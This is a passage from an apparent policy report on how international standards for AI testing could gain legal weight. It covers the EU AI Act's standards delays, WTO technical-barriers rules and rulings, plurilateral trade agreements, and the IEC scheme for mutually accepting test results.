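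The link with ISO and IEC can hardly be the main cause of the delay. EN 18286, a purely European project, overtook the joint standard on record-keeping but reached the enquiry vote only a few weeks before it.

The EU responded by postponing the law's deadlines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that made the change, cites the missing standards as one reason. A committee of experts, many from the companies concerned, had in effect delayed the law by not finishing the standards on time. High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, now have to comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

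That is an uncomfortable amount of influence for a private process, and EU institutions have begun to respond. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the general rules on standards to cut the average time for setting one from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission would set clearer deadlines and specify when "common specifications" can stand in for standards that aren't ready. In November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

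Under certain conditions, the October proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute and allow wider use of specifications from outside the European system. If it passes, a testing method written elsewhere might reach European law without going through ISO first. That could be faster, but countries outside Europe would lose the vote they would have had in an ISO committee.

This work does not yet cover general-purpose models, which are the ones AI safety institutes mainly test. The AI Act has separate rules for these models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. Instead, it points developers to a code of practice, which doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Because Europe has no competing standard for these models, this is a good time to agree on a shared method.

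Annex Z suggests how such a method could fit different laws. SC 42 could publish a method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, including how many attempts to allow and how to score them. Each government could then add the pass mark its law requires. This would work only where the laws require the same measurement. If European law also required a test for discrimination, an annex to a cyberattack test couldn't supply it, and Europe would have to write another standard, as it did for quality management.

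## How the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement gives international standards legal weight

CEN and CENELEC can make 34 countries adopt a standard. Nobody has that power worldwide, but the WTO has a weaker version. Under its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, each government decides whether to regulate a product. But if two governments decide to regulate toys, both normally have to start from the same ISO document, so they can end up with similar laws without ever having discussed toy safety with each other.

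### From standard to regulation

A country might want to ban the sale of household robots that use AI to navigate if attackers can easily take them over. It would then draft a technical regulation, in this case a law with a security test and a pass mark.

Article 2.2 allows a country to pursue any legitimate objective, and gives as examples national security, the prevention of deception, and the protection of health, safety and the environment. Its law must not restrict trade more than that objective requires.

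Under Article 2.4, if a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, the country must use it, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the law. It need not do so if the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for the country's objective, for instance because of its climate or a fundamental technological problem. If the international test gave an attacker only one attempt at the robot, and the country could show that real attackers keep trying, it would have a good reason to depart from the standard.

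Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a law isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the objectives named in Article 2.2 and is "in accordance with" the international standard. Another member can still try to prove that it is. "In accordance with" seems to demand a closer match than "as a basis" in Article 2.4, so a country that took the international test but changed some details might satisfy Article 2.4 without earning the presumption. The presumption also doesn't cover other duties. A country that tested foreign robots and exempted its own would breach the ban on discrimination in Article 2.1, even if it copied the test exactly.

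Fontanelli's *ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law* (2011) challenges the common view that WTO endorsement makes international standards binding. The agreement's text partly supports this challenge. It does not require a country without a law on robots to pass one, and it lets a country depart from a standard for a good reason. But a government that ignores a relevant standard may have to defend that choice before a WTO panel, which ISO and IEC cannot make it do on their own.

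Two countries may also reach the same level of safety through different rules. Article 2.7 requires each to give "positive consideration" to accepting the other's regulation as equivalent, provided it is satisfied that the regulation meets the objectives of its own rules. The country only has to consider this, so it can still refuse. Article 2.8 favours rules about performance over rules about design, which makes equivalence easier to judge. For example, a limit on how often attacks succeed lets manufacturers choose their own defences.

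AI safety institutes test products rather than regulate them, so Article 5 may matter more to their work. It covers conformity assessment, which is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a requirement. Under Article 5.4, a government that requires such proof must base its procedure on relevant international guides or recommendations. It can depart from them if they are inappropriate, but must explain why if another member asks. The Agreement also encourages governments to accept test results from abroad.

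### Notification and the TBT Committee

Article 2.9 applies when a draft law could significantly affect other members' trade and either departs from the relevant international standard or has none to follow. While it can still change the text, the country must publish a notice, tell other members through the WTO Secretariat which products the law would cover and why, send copies on request and take written comments into account. The Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Committee), in which every WTO member has a seat, recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments.

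In an emergency involving safety, health, the environment or national security, Article 2.10 allows a government to skip these steps and notify other WTO members after it adopts the law. For example, a government that discovered a dangerous flaw in a robot already on sale could act that day.

Members have sent roughly 4,000 notifications a year in the 2020s. A member that objects to another's measure can raise it in the Committee as a "specific trade concern". In its late-2025 monitoring report, the WTO counted 201 such concerns discussed over the review period, 11 of them persistent. In most new regular notifications, members gave human health or safety as the main objective.

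The Committee held its 100th meeting in November 2026 and discussed 79 concerns, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). Britain, Australia and Canada reported progress on one of their earlier concerns, about Indonesia's law on halal products. The Committee can't order a government to change anything, but it gives exporters' governments a chance to object early, when changing a draft is much less trouble for the regulator than losing a legal case later.

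This arrangement could suit AI safety institutes better than the formal duties do. An institute could read another country's draft testing rule and explain, through its own government, why the test would give misleading results. The two countries wouldn't need to belong to the same network, because both governments already sit on the Committee.

### A code for the bodies that write standards

The duties above apply to governments that regulate. Annex 3 contains a separate code of good practice for bodies that write voluntary standards. Under the code, these bodies are to base their standards on international ones where they can, avoid duplicating other bodies' work, publish a work programme every six months and normally allow 60 days for comments on a draft.

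Central government standards bodies have to comply with the WTO's code under Article 4.1, which Du discusses in *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. For private and regional bodies, governments only have to take the reasonable measures available to them to get them to comply. A WTO note comparing the code with an ISO/IEC guide points out that any standards body in a member's territory can accept the code, even one that doesn't work by consensus.

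The code might therefore apply to an AI safety institute that published a standard for testing household robots, since the institute belongs to a central government. That would depend on whether the document counted as a standard and the institute as a standardising body. The code wouldn't cover a report on one model's test results, because the report would be neither a rule nor a guideline for repeated use.

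### Whose standards count as international

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names three bodies whose standards it recognises: the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food, the World Organisation for Animal Health (under its earlier name) and the International Plant Protection Convention. The TBT Agreement has no such list. It defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, so governments and judges have to work out which bodies qualify.

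Governments disagree about which bodies can write international standards. The United States holds that a private body can if its process is open enough, even if companies and individual engineers vote instead of countries. The EU prefers bodies with national delegations. Its trade agreement with Japan names ISO, IEC and several others, while the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has no list and relies on six principles that the TBT Committee adopted in 2000.

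| Principle | What the Committee asks of a standards body | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Give interested parties in all WTO members easy access to its plans, proposals and results, and time to comment | Circulating drafts only to its own members |
| Openness | Let relevant bodies from all WTO members join without discrimination and take part at every stage | Letting outsiders comment only on the finished text |
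| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile opposing views | Writing a test that only one company's product can pass |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulators' and markets' needs without distorting competition or holding back innovation | Keeping a test that current products have made useless |
| Coherence | Avoid overlapping with other international bodies' work | Starting a rival standard without contacting the committee already writing one |
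| Development dimension | Find practical ways for developing countries to take part | Relying on meetings that poorer countries can't afford to attend |

SAC/TC 265's *世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求?*, a bilingual guide from a Chinese national standards committee, includes the wording on transparency from the WTO's six principles for international standards, so the principles are familiar in both the US and China. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* describes the Directives as a procedure to safeguard these principles.

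A small group of governments would find it hard to meet all the principles, and the Committee didn't explain what would happen to a standard that met only four or five of them. Two disputes have partly clarified this.

### Sardines: a standard without proven consensus

A European regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" on tins for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, found mainly in the eastern North Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Peru exports a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex standard for tinned sardines allowed sellers to use the name for the Pacific species too, if they qualified it with a country, a region or the species, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru brought a case in 2001, arguing that Europe should have based its regulation on this standard. The food-safety agreement didn't apply, because the dispute was about a name rather than a health risk.

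The European Communities replied that only standards adopted by consensus count, and that nobody had shown Codex had adopted this one by consensus. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes at the time, rejected the argument in 2002. According to InforMEA's summary of the ruling, a recognised body doesn't have to approve a document by consensus for it to meet the definition of a standard. The judges relied on a note in Annex 1 of the Agreement, which states that the international standards community works by consensus but that the Agreement also covers documents not based on consensus.

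The Appellate Body also found that Europe hadn't used the standard "as a basis" for its regulation, since the two contradicted each other. The first-stage panel had asked Europe to show that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate, but the Appellate Body held that Peru, as the complainant, had to show that it was effective and appropriate. It found that Peru had done so, partly because the evidence didn't show that most European consumers took "sardines" to mean only the European fish. The EU changed its regulation in 2003 to allow qualified names.

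An AI standard therefore doesn't necessarily lose legal weight because the vote on it was close. An SC 42 document that passed over sustained opposition from China or America could still be an international standard under the Agreement. The same reasoning might cover a Technical Specification, which is easier to approve, although the case didn't concern one. A government that disliked the document would have some protection, because its opponent would bear the burden of proving that the SC 42 test would achieve the government's aim.

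### Tuna: a body that countries could join only by invitation

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and some crews catch the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets. Much of Mexico's fleet used this method. American law denied the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught this way, even when an observer on board certified that no dolphin had died or been seriously injured. Fishing countries had agreed on a different definition of "dolphin-safe" in the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), which allowed the label in such cases. Mexico argued that the United States should have used that definition.

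Nobody had to put the label on a tin, and Americans could legally buy tuna without it. The judges still treated the American rules as a technical regulation, because the rules controlled every use of the phrase "dolphin-safe" on a tuna product. Government rules that only controlled who could describe a robot as "safety-tested" could come under the Agreement in the same way.

The panel that first heard the case accepted the AIDCP definition as an international standard, but found that Mexico hadn't shown it to be effective and appropriate for the American objectives. *Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement* (2014), a chapter of the appeal report, records that each side appealed the finding that went against it. It also gives the panel's test for an international standardising organisation, which covered a body "whose membership is open to the relevant national body of every country".

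In May 2012 the Appellate Body ruled that the AIDCP definition was not an international standard. It first considered the body that had approved the definition, rather than the definition's content. An international standard must come from a body that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The judges interpreted "open" using the six principles in the Committee's 2000 decision. They treated that decision as an agreement among WTO members on how to interpret the treaty, so a body has to be open without discrimination at every stage of its work. The panel in the sardines case had called the same decision a statement of policy preference.

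A country that wanted to join the AIDCP needed an invitation, and the existing parties had to agree by consensus to issue it. Mexico maintained that the invitation was a formality. The judges answered that Mexico hadn't proved that an invitation followed automatically once a country expressed interest. The AIDCP was therefore not open, and the United States had no duty to start from its definition. (The United States lost on a different point, discrimination, and had to revise its rules before the Appellate Body accepted them in 2018.)

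*Tuna* (2012), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, notes that even the WTO would fail this test, since a country can't join it automatically either, and finds it curious that informal standards must meet a stricter benchmark than treaties. One answer is that a treaty binds only the countries that accept it, whereas an international standard can create duties for a WTO member that voted against it. It seems fair that such a member should at least have had the right to take part.

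Even ISO could fail the test if it were read very strictly, because Taiwan has been a WTO member since 2002 but has no member body in ISO. In practice, governments treat ISO standards as international, and a judge would probably be reluctant to disqualify all of them for this reason.

### Would the AI safety institutes' documents count?

Under the tuna ruling, a body isn't open if its existing members decide whom to invite, unless someone can show that the invitation is automatic. The judges didn't consider AI or an informal network of government laboratories, so applying their reasoning to the Network is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

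Nobody appears to have a right to join the Network, and most WTO members don't belong to it. In a dispute over its evaluation guidance, a panel following the tuna ruling would probably find that the guidance wasn't an international standard. Publishing drafts for comment would improve transparency but wouldn't make the Network open, because openness depends on who can join and take part.

The Network's informality might matter less than its membership. The Appellate Body accepted that a standards body need not be a full organisation with a constitution. It also thought a body could have recognised activities in standardisation even if it had developed only one standard. So a lightly structured network could perhaps qualify if it admitted the relevant body of any WTO member that asked.

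Even if the guidance failed the test, network members could still write it into their laws, but they wouldn't get the presumption in Article 2.5, and other countries would have no duty to use it. Members could also cite it under Article 2.2, which requires governments to consider "available scientific and technical information" when they assess a risk. Good evidence that a testing method works is useful in a dispute, regardless of who developed it.

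If SC 42 publishes a test that differs from the Network's, and the Agreement covers the product, a Network member writing a new law would have to start from the SC 42 document, even if its own institute preferred the Network's. The member could argue that the SC 42 test was ineffective, and the Network's research might support that argument. But the member would be defending a document written by ten Network members against one that China and dozens of other countries had helped to write.

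The safer course is for a national body to propose the Network's text to SC 42 for adoption. The judges looked at the body that approves a standard, so a text that began in a closed group should count as an international standard once an open body has approved it. This too is an inference, because the AIDCP never sent its definition to such a body. A panel might also ask whether countries outside the Network had a real chance to change the text, so the Network has a legal reason to consult them before the text goes to SC 42.

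Some governments may prefer the guidance to have no special status, because the Network can then revise a test when a new model makes it obsolete, and its members can drop a method that doesn't work, without worrying that a law depends on it. This is sensible while the methods are still changing quickly, but it becomes a weakness once governments want to make the tests compulsory.

### Does the Agreement reach AI models?

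The household robot was an easy example because it is a physical product. The Agreement applies to "all products, including industrial and agricultural products", and a note in Annex 1 excludes services. The Agreement therefore covers AI inside a car, a lift or a medical scanner. It is much less certain whether it covers a model on a remote server.

A customer who pays to use such a model over the internet receives no object, so the transaction looks like a service, and the WTO's services agreement, GATS, would be the more natural place to look. GATS also refers to international standards, and a footnote uses the same test of a body open to all WTO members. But its rule is weaker, because it creates no general duty to base regulations on those standards. Judges take account of the international standards a country applies when they assess whether its licensing requirements and technical standards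 undermine its commitments on services.

A company can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Governments have treated software on a disc as a good because the disc is one, but they have never agreed whether the same software is a good when downloaded. For years they avoided part of the problem with a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the moratorium had lapsed by October 2026 and that the Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, took no decision on it. The lapse removes a barrier to charging duties but doesn't settle whether a download is a good.

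Whether a law fits the definition of a technical regulation also depends on its content. A rule that a robot must resist a certain attack fits more easily than a rule that a developer must appoint a safety officer and report incidents, which concerns the company rather than a product's characteristics. Much regulation of the most capable models concerns companies in this way. The Agreement also excludes specifications that governments write for their own purchases, so a ministry could require a safety test for the models it buys without following Article 2.4.

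Governments sometimes notify a measure before it is clear whether the Agreement covers it. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in 2021, although the Act covers AI services as well as AI in products. Notification takes little effort and doesn't commit the EU to the view that the whole law falls under the Agreement.

The WTO has also begun to discuss AI more directly. Bahamas Trade Info's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the TBT Committee was preparing sessions on critical and emerging technologies for that November. At a session on data standards in November 2026, speakers warned that diverging regulations raise costs for exporters, above all for small firms in developing economies. Diverging AI tests would raise costs in the same way.

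China has also raised AI in the WTO committee for the Information Technology Agreement, which removes tariffs on products such as computers and chips among the members that have joined it. *世贸组织研讨会聚焦信息技术协定支持人工智能发展* (焦, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a seminar that the committee held in June on the initiative of China and Thailand. China's ambassador, Li Yongjie, called for members to study adding AI-enabled products to the agreement and criticised unilateral export controls. Thailand's ambassador wanted more discussion of several subjects, including international AI standards. More tariff-free AI hardware would mean more AI products to which the TBT Agreement clearly applies, though neither proposal would make a model on a server count as a good.

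### National security

Many of the institutes' tests concern weapons and cyberattacks, so governments would probably invoke national security in a dispute. Under the Agreement, national security is a legitimate objective for a regulation (Article 2.2), a ground for skipping advance notice (Article 2.10) and a reason for departing from an international testing guide (Article 5.4). Article 10.8 also allows a government to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, so an institute wouldn't have to show a trading partner its questions on biological weapons.

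None of these provisions fully exempts a security regulation from the rule against unnecessary restrictions on trade. If a country banned all foreign household robots to prevent spying, another member could argue that a security test would serve the same purpose with less harm to trade.

The WTO's main treaty on goods, the GATT, has a broader exception. Article XXI lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States argues that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019, a panel in a transit dispute between Ukraine and Russia disagreed and held that it could check whether such an emergency existed. Lawyers also disagree about whether the GATT exception can excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement, which is a separate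 agreement without an equivalent article.

### Rulings that a loser can block

WTO members enforce the rules through a dispute procedure. *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021) describes this procedure and the controversies that halted its upper level, the Appellate Body. The United States complained that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments. An appeal needs three judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear a case.

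WTO panels can still rule on disputes, but a losing member can appeal to the Appellate Body, which can't hear cases, and the panel's report then isn't binding. Some members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not. Members discussed wider reforms at the General Council in October 2026, again without a decision.

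This weakens the Agreement most between the United States and China, where a dispute over AI would be most serious. If China complained that an American test for AI products ignored an SC 42 standard, and a panel agreed, the United States could block the ruling by appealing. China could do the same if it lost to the United States. A dispute between China and the EU could still reach a binding result, because both have accepted the arbitration arrangement.

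## WTO agreements that only some members join

The TBT Agreement binds every WTO member, but the agreement it replaced in 1995 bound only the governments that signed it. Some WTO agreements, called plurilateral agreements, still bind only the members that join them. They differ considerably in how they treat countries that haven't joined.

| Agreement | Whom it binds | Who benefits | Who may join later | Who can block |
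|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Code (1979) | Its parties | Mainly its parties, though outsiders kept their older trade rights | Any member of the old trade treaty, by accepting the Code | Nobody could keep such a country out |
| Government Procurement Agreement | Its parties | Suppliers from the parties | WTO members, on terms they negotiate with the parties | Any party can hold up a newcomer |
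| Information Technology Agreement | Its participants | All WTO members | Any WTO member, on terms it agrees with the participants | Large traders could have stopped it from starting by staying out |
| E-commerce agreement (2026) | Members that ratify it, once it is in force | Its parties | Any WTO member, by accepting it | Any WTO member can keep it out of the WTO rulebook |

### The Standards Code and the single undertaking

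Before the WTO existed, governments negotiated trade rules under the GATT. The Tokyo Round of these talks ended in 1979 with several separate codes, including the Standards Code on technical barriers to trade. Thirty-two governments signed it at first. Others joined later, such as Egypt in 1983 and Australia in 1992, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Still, fewer than half of the GATT's members had joined the code by the time the WTO took over.

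The Standards Code already required governments to base their regulations on international standards and to give notice of drafts that departed from them. But they owed this notice, and the chance to comment, only to other parties. If Canada had planned a safety rule for radios in 1982, it would have had to consider written comments from Brazil, a party, but not from Egypt, which had signed the Code but not yet ratified it. The GATT secretariat note *Legal Status of Signatories* explains that a government in Egypt's position was not yet a party.

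Egypt still had some protection. In November 1979 the GATT members recorded that the codes did not affect the existing rights of members that had not joined them. Those rights included most-favoured-nation treatment, which requires each member to give every other member terms as good as those it gives any other country. Once the rule was in force, Egypt could insist that Canada treat its radios no worse than Brazil's.

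Outsiders thus kept their right to equal treatment without taking on the Code's duties, and governments had to keep track of which code applied to which trading partner. In the next round of talks, from 1986 to 1994, they made nearly the whole result a "single undertaking". A country had to accept all the main agreements, including the new TBT Agreement, or stay out of the WTO. Developing countries that wanted better access for their textiles and farm goods also had to accept rules on patents and services. The United States and the European Communities left the old GATT after joining the WTO, so a country that refused would have lost its right to equal treatment in both markets.

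The TBT Agreement's central duty on international standards closely follows the wording of the Code, which most of the countries bound by the Agreement had never joined. Those countries could help revise the text in the second round, but they started from one that a minority of countries had been using for years.

### Government procurement: benefits for parties only

The Government Procurement Agreement (GPA) stayed outside the single undertaking. Each party lists the public bodies and types of contract that it will open to suppliers from the other parties. If a listed Canadian ministry buys computers under a large enough contract, it has to let a Japanese company compete on equal terms, but it doesn't have to do the same for a Brazilian company, because Brazil is not a party. This difference in treatment is lawful because the WTO's main treaties largely exempt government purchases from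 their rules against discrimination. The Office of the US Trade Representative's page *WTO Government Procurement Agreement* lists 21 parties, with the EU and its 27 member states counted as one.

Under the GPA, public buyers should also base their technical specifications on existing international standards where appropriate. This rule applies to services as well as goods, so it could cover a ministry paying for access to an AI model on a remote server, whereas the TBT Agreement might not.

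Countries can attend the GPA committee's meetings as observers before committing to the agreement, but observers have no part in the committee's decisions. When Thailand became an observer in 2015, it called this a chance to learn about the agreement and eventually contribute to it, according to Scoop's *Australia launches bid to join government procurement pact*.

To join the Government Procurement Agreement, a country lists the government purchasing it would open to suppliers from the other parties. The parties say what is missing, and the country improves its offer until every party is satisfied. China promised the United States in 2006 that it would start talks, and it applied in December 2007. Its 2011 offer included provincial and municipal bodies for the first time, according to the WTO's *Government Procurement Agreement* (2012). Its seventh offer, in 2019, added 16 state-owned enterprises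 and 36 local colleges and universities, according to China Daily's *China submits seventh bid for WTO's GPA*. China is still not a party, while Australia applied in 2015 and joined in 2019.

Size partly explains the difference. China's public bodies and state enterprises buy so much that the parties have good reason to hold out for a better offer. But because every party must agree, a rival can also keep a country waiting for other reasons, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind a delay.

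Joining the WTO itself involves similar bargaining. A government normally starts as an observer and is expected to open membership talks within five years. A working party examines its laws while individual members negotiate with it over access to its market. China applied to rejoin the GATT in 1986 and entered the WTO in 2001, after accepting some conditions that had never applied to the founding members.

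### Information technology: benefits for everyone

Each participant in the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) writes its tariff cuts into its tariff schedule, the list of maximum duties it promises to all WTO members. A WTO member that keeps its own tariffs on computers and other products the agreement covers can therefore still export them to participants duty-free. A presentation at an APEC workshop called this a potential free-rider problem.

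Under the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), no participant had to cut tariffs until the participants together accounted for about 90% of world trade in these products. The 29 governments that agreed to the declaration in December 1996 accounted for about 83%. By late March 1997 there were 40 participants, accounting for 92.5%, and the cuts could begin that July, according to the WTO's *Elimination of tariffs on computer products by year 2000 agreed* (1997). India was one of the 11 that joined in those months, and one of seven participants that had until 2005, rather than 2000, to remove tariffs on a few products.

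The threshold left free riders with only 7.5% of the trade, which the others could tolerate. It also meant no government had to open its market first and hope its competitors would follow.

China joined the Information Technology Agreement in 2003. The WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026) lists 84 current participants, 56 of which have also joined a 2015 expansion to another 201 products. All 166 WTO members benefit from the tariff cuts. The same report mentions new technical input from China, Britain and the United States on a long-running disagreement over how to classify some products. Chinese and American officials can work on a narrow technical question in this committee even if relations between their countries are poor elsewhere.

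### Electronic commerce: a subgroup without the WTO's approval

The e-commerce agreement covers matters such as electronic signatures, contracts and customs forms. Kanth (2026) reports in *MC14* that the United States pressed for the talks in 2017 but didn't join the resulting agreement. China joined, but India never took part.

The e-commerce group wants its agreement added to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, which already includes the GPA. Adding an agreement requires a consensus of all WTO members, so a single objection can stop it. The ITA never needed this step because its participants only changed their own tariff schedules. The e-commerce group asked the General Council for a decision in February and December 2025 and failed both times.

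At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the group didn't formally put the agreement to the ministers, according to the trade newsletter Geneva Watch (2026). Sixty-six members announced that they would apply it among themselves while still seeking to add it to Annex 4. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) sets out their terms. The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU counts as 27, so its acceptance and 18 others would be enough. Any WTO member can join without negotiating an offer, or can attend the committee as an observer. Two parties can decline to apply the agreement to each other. It creates no rights or duties for members that stay out.

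Under the interim terms, appeals go to arbitrators, so a party that loses a dispute can't block the ruling.

India objects more to how the group is introducing the e-commerce rules than to the rules themselves. In July it asked what institutional basis the interim arrangements had and warned that they could set a precedent. Pakistan said it had no problem with the agreement's substance, but objected to the group's plan to use the WTO's secretariat and director-general without consulting the other members. The United States said that this was not a WTO agreement. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) notes that some of the critics normally support agreements that only some members join.

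The agreement was still blocked at the October General Council. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States argued the director-general had no authority to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives the ratifications, and that the EU disagreed. The participants are going ahead. The Swiss Federal Council, for example, is consulting on the agreement until 28 January 2027. The next ministerial conference is not due until 2028.

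India also refused in Yaoundé to let a separate agreement on investment into Annex 4, although about 60 delegations urged its inclusion, according to ELP's *WTO Ministerial Conference 14* (2026). India wants members to settle general safeguards for plurilateral agreements before admitting any particular one, and it proposed some in September. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) concludes that nobody will know for a long time whether this means India's resistance is softening.

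### The case for and against clubs

Economists often call such groups clubs. A club can move faster than the full membership because it doesn't have to wait for the least willing country. The ITA's participants went from a declaration to an agreed programme of tariff cuts in less than four months. Clubs can also make deeper commitments. The GPA's parties let one another's companies compete for government contracts that most WTO members still reserve for their own companies or award as they like.

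But a smaller group isn't always quick or ambitious. The e-commerce talks began in 2019, and the participants finished the text only in 2024, leaving out some of the most valuable and contentious subjects, including the free flow of data across borders and governments' access to source code. The group included China, the EU and Japan, so it had many of the disagreements that a worldwide negotiation would have.

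The main argument against agreements that only some WTO members join is that the countries outside have no say in rules they may later need to accept. This was less of a problem with the TBT Agreement, because newcomers could help revise it. A country joining the e-commerce agreement now gets a finished text and can amend it only if the existing parties agree.

Outsiders also worry that equal treatment will become a privilege for those who join. The United States wants to reform the most-favoured-nation rule. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, told G20 trade ministers in October that India could not support making most-favoured-nation treatment conditional on obligations that only some members had chosen (webindia123's *India cannot support making MFN conditional* (2026)). The e-commerce agreement doesn't impose such a condition, but the American proposal makes India's concern about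 precedents easier to understand.

Staying out also has disadvantages. Mehta argues in *India's WTO Paradox* (2026) that India should shape such rules from within, and that its resistance conflicts with its own domestic reforms. Other governments also have mixed positions. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group has nothing positive to say about plurilateral agreements in the debate on WTO reform, yet two-thirds of its members are in the investment agreement.

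The case for a club seems strongest when the club doesn't harm outsiders and lets them join on known terms. The ITA and the e-commerce agreement come closer to meeting these conditions than the GPA, where a country can make seven offers and still not know what would be enough to join.

### Which design fits AI safety

Suppose a group of countries requires developers to test whether new models can break into computer systems, and to add safeguards before release. A hospital in Brazil would then be safer from attacks that use those models, even if Brazil had not joined the group or spent anything on testing. The members couldn't withhold this benefit from Brazil. Such a safety standard therefore most resembles the ITA and has the same free-rider problem, because a country could benefit from the protection without making its own developers pay for tests.

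Governments could use a threshold here as well, making the tests compulsory only once the countries that together have nearly all the developers of the most capable models have accepted them. Neither the United States nor China would then have to burden its companies before the other did. Without both, the group would be well short of the threshold, however many other countries joined.

The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) is only a partial precedent for an AI safety agreement. Countries outside the ITA in 1997 could keep their tariffs without doing much damage to anyone else. But one dangerous model from a country outside a safety agreement could do harm everywhere, including in countries that test carefully, so covering 90% of developers might not be nearly enough. Compliance would also be harder to check. An exporter soon finds out if a customs office still charges a tariff, but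 a foreign government may have no way of knowing whether a developer ran a test properly.

A group can limit some benefits to its members, as the GPA does. Members could share sensitive test questions only with one another, or accept only one another's test results, so their developers wouldn't have to repeat the same tests in each country. This would give outsiders a reason to join, but if the terms were as hard to meet as the GPA's have been for China, the group could lack a country whose models it most needs to cover.

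## How IEC members accept one another's test results

Under mutual recognition, countries accept one another's test results or certificates. IEC's members have done this for electrical products since 1985, when IEC took over an older European scheme. This is the part of IEC's work most similar to that of AI safety institutes, which mostly run tests.

The CB (certification bodies) Scheme covers the safety of products such as batteries, kettles and medical equipment. IECEE, the IEC system that runs it, describes the ideal as "one product, one test, one mark, where applicable" in *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates*. The scheme has 54 member countries, 94 certification bodies and 577 testing laboratories, according to *The CB Scheme statistics for 2025 now available* (2026) by the Norwegian certifier Nemko. The certification bodies issued 134,403 certificates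 in 2025, 7.4% more than the year before.

### Recognising certificates and issuing them

A national certification body approves electrical products in its own country and may not make or sell such products. A country can have several of these bodies. IECEE's *National certification bodies* listed seven for China and five for the United States in November 2025. Most of these bodies use approved laboratories to do the testing and take responsibility for it.

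Some certification bodies only recognise certificates, meaning they accept other bodies' certificates as a basis for approving products at home. Others also issue certificates for use abroad. Under the tenth edition of the scheme's rules (IECEE, 2006), a body must recognise other bodies' certificates for a standard before it can issue its own for that standard, so no country can have its test results accepted abroad while refusing everyone else's. The rules are now in their 24th edition.

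Fifteen of the listed bodies recognise certificates but do not issue them. Kenya's body recognises certificates for 224 standards, so Kenya can rely on foreign tests without having a laboratory in the scheme. India's recognises them for three, the minimum that IECEE (2025) requires of an active member country. A country that falls below the minimum becomes an observer without a vote. Any member can also challenge another to prove that it recognises certificates in practice.

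### A kettle made in China and sold in Kenya

Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell an electric kettle it makes in Kenya. Certification bodies in both countries cover the IEC standard for kettles. The company applies to the Chinese body, which must arrange testing within a month. An approved laboratory tests a sample and fills in a common test report. IECEE's *About the CB Scheme* describes this report as a clause-by-clause checklist of the standard, with photographs and circuit diagrams. If the kettle passes, the Chinese body issues a certificate, which is valid only with the report attached.

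Kenya's own standard might differ from IEC's, for example by requiring a different plug. Each country must declare such national differences, and IECEE publishes them. The company can ask the Chinese laboratory to test for Kenya's differences at the same time and add the results to the report.

The company then applies to the Kenyan body, which checks that the kettle is the one the laboratory tested. IECEE encourages bodies to deal with these applications within 15 working days.

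| Step | Does Kenya repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Tests against the IEC standard | Normally no |
| Tests for Kenya's declared differences | Only if the Chinese report doesn't cover them |
| Checking the kettle's identity | Kenya does this itself and may ask for a sample |
| Application, fees and any factory inspection | Yes, as Kenyan rules require |
| Decision to approve the kettle | Kenya makes its own |

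The Kenyan body keeps the right to test further but should do so as little as possible. It can challenge a certificate that is more than three years old. If it thinks the Chinese body made a mistake and the two can't agree, either can take the case to IECEE's board of appeal.

### Why the Kenyan body trusts the report

The written standard specifies for both countries what to measure, under what conditions, and what counts as a pass. Where its wording is unclear, IECEE's committee of testing laboratories publishes an interpretation that all the laboratories must follow.

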